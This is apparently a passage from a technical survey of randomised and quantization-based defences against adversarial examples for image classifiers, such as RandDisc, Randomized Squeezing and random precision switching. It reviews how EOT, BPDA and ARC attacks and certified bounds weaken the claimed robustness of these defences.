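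However, the settings in the paper don't support certificates at that budget. With s = 100 and τ = 0.15, the term for the centres alone is 22 at ε = 0.1, and is below 0.5 only when ε is below 0.015. The certified MNIST results may have used fixed centres, which remove this term.

On ImageNet, the certificate covers only budgets below 0.1 on the 0–255 scale, because the divergence adds up over the roughly 268,000 values in a 299 × 299 colour image. Rounding cut the bound on this divergence to about a third, but the divergence grows with the square of the budget, so the certified budget grew by a factor of only about 1.7. Values in an ordinary 8-bit image change in steps of 1, so an attacker who must submit such an image can't make a change small enough for the certificate to cover.

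At ε = 1, RandDisc's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 0%, the lower bound from the certificate, and 56%, the upper bound from the PGD attack. No attack can invalidate a certificate, but an image without one may still be robust.

A certificate for a random defence applies to the majority vote, not to a single run. If D is close to M²/2, the correct label may win the vote by very little, and an attacker who resubmits the image will soon get a wrong label. Other methods certify far more on MNIST. Interval bound propagation trains a network while tracking the range of values each layer can take. Zhang and Liang cite its certified accuracy on MNIST as 97.7%, which is higher than the 94.4% RandDisc kept against a single attack.

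### Randomized Squeezing

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler defence called Randomized Squeezing. It adds uniform noise between −δ and δ to each pixel value, clips the result to between 0 and 1, and then applies one of the squeezers from feature squeezing, such as bit-depth reduction. The network classifies the resulting image, whereas feature squeezing compares two outputs to detect an attack.

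The first tests used attackers who know the network but not the defence. On ImageNet, five-bit rounding had an average accuracy of 30.6% against nine attacks, and adding noise with δ = 0.1 raised this to 68.0%. But the same noise without rounding gave 67.8%, so the rounding contributed almost nothing. Clean accuracy fell from 69.4% to 63.0%. On MNIST, where two-level rounding already blocked many attacks, the noise slightly lowered the average, from 62.7% to 61.0%.

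Sharad and colleagues then attacked several defences with full knowledge of how they worked, using 100 ImageNet photographs and a random target label for each. They used EOT alone against a defence that randomly crops and rescales the image, BPDA alone against uniform noise without rounding, and both against Randomized Squeezing with bit-depth reduction. The table shows how many iterations each attack took to raise the target label's average probability to 0.6.

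| Defence | Attack | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping and rescaling | EOT | 20 to 50, depending on crop size |
| Uniform noise, δ = 0.1 | BPDA | 35 |
| Uniform noise, δ = 0.2 | BPDA | 100 |
| Randomized Squeezing, δ = 0.1 | BPDA with EOT | 45 |
| Randomized Squeezing, δ = 0.2 | BPDA with EOT | 140 |

The target class's probability approached 1 against all the defences as the number of iterations increased. Without noise, it reached 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. Noise also meant that the attacker had to change the image more. Confident adversarial examples needed a normalised ℓ2 distance above 0.035 at δ = 0.2, compared with less than 0.02 without noise.

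The noise suits the straight-through estimator. At δ = 0.1, it covers a range of 0.2, which is exactly three bins of a four-bit quantizer. Away from the ends of the pixel range, the average output therefore has a slope of 1, the same as the identity surrogate's. With five bits, the slope is 0.97 where the noise range covers six thresholds and 1.13 where it covers seven.

Sharad and colleagues concluded that none of these defences stops an attacker with full knowledge, but suggested that the extra effort they demand might be enough protection when the attacker has little time or must keep the perturbation small. A few hundred iterations are a weak obstacle. The limit on perturbation size is more promising, but the experiment let the perturbation grow until the attack succeeded, so it did not measure robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

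### Switching precision at random

A defence can also make the rounding random by picking a new bit width for each input. *Double-Win Quant* (2021), by Fu, Yu and colleagues, observes that attacks transfer poorly between different precisions of the same adversarially trained network. Its defence therefore switches precision at random in training and use, so the attacker doesn't know which version will classify the image. The paper claims much higher robustness than the full-precision network.

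Later measurements only partly support the premise. *David and Goliath* found that AutoAttack and C&W examples made on full-precision networks transferred well to 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The loss was at most 5.6 percentage points without a defence and reached 17.2 points with training-based defences.

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) builds random precision switching into hardware for small devices to improve both robustness and efficiency. An attacker who prepares an image for one precision has to rely on it transferring to the others, so a fair test must average over all the precisions at each step of the attack.

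A network that switches precision is in effect a randomised ensemble with a few members, and the average loss can be the wrong objective for an attack on such an ensemble to maximise. Across five network designs and four datasets with an ℓ∞ budget, Dbouk and Shanbhag found that their ARC attack reduced the accuracy of ensembles by 14 to 20 points more than PGD on the average loss did. When they varied the mixing probabilities in ensembles of two networks, the best policy under ARC was always to use the adversarially trained network alone. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* reports that a later attack, ARC-R, is stronger than ARC on CIFAR-10 ensembles.

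The drop might be smaller here because the members share one set of weights, whereas those ensembles contained separately trained networks. But precision switching relies on poor transfer between members, which also makes the average loss a misleading target. No published study appears to have run ARC against random precision switching.

In the one later test of Double-Win Quant, Guesmi and colleagues found that LAVAN adversarial patches succeeded 76% to 88% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% to 87% on ImageNet, depending on the bit width. This shows that the training gives little protection against patches. The results don't show how robust the defence is to small changes across the whole image. They also don't appear to cover random switching between bit widths during use, because they are reported separately for each bit width.

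### Stochastic rounding and stochastic ternary quantization

Stochastic rounding rounds a value up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on how close it is to each level. This is equivalent to adding uniform noise one bin wide and then rounding normally, so the attacker needs a surrogate as well as EOT. The identity is an exact surrogate only if the model behind the quantizer is linear.

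*Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks* (2023) uses stochastic quantization on the input and inside the network, and adds a training penalty based on mutual information, a measure of how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. The paper's attacks averaged over all the random samples in the ensemble. Under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 5/255, the defended network had 53.13% accuracy and the ordinary network had 7.81%.

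The two figures equal 34/64 and 5/64, which suggests that the test used 64 images or a small multiple of that. With 64 images, the margin of error for the first figure is about 12 percentage points. The attack took 10 to 40 steps and was probably too weak, because even an undefended network's accuracy should fall to almost 0% at this budget. No later evaluation of this defence appears to exist.

Zakariyya and colleagues used stochastic ternary quantization for their microcontroller network. This method is random only during training. It randomly selects a share of the weights, favouring those with small rounding errors, and rounds each to one of three values, leaving the rest at full precision. The share grows over time and may eventually cover the whole network. Zakariyya and colleagues argue that the noise in this process also makes the network robust to perturbations.

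Learning to tolerate random errors does not ensure robustness to changes an attacker chooses. If the finished network is fully rounded and uses no random draws, every run gives the same answer, so averaging over runs with EOT has no effect. The appropriate attack is then the one for an ordinary low-bit network, with a surrogate for any rounded activations, a check for saturated logits, and enough steps to use the whole budget. No independent study appears to have attacked the network this way.
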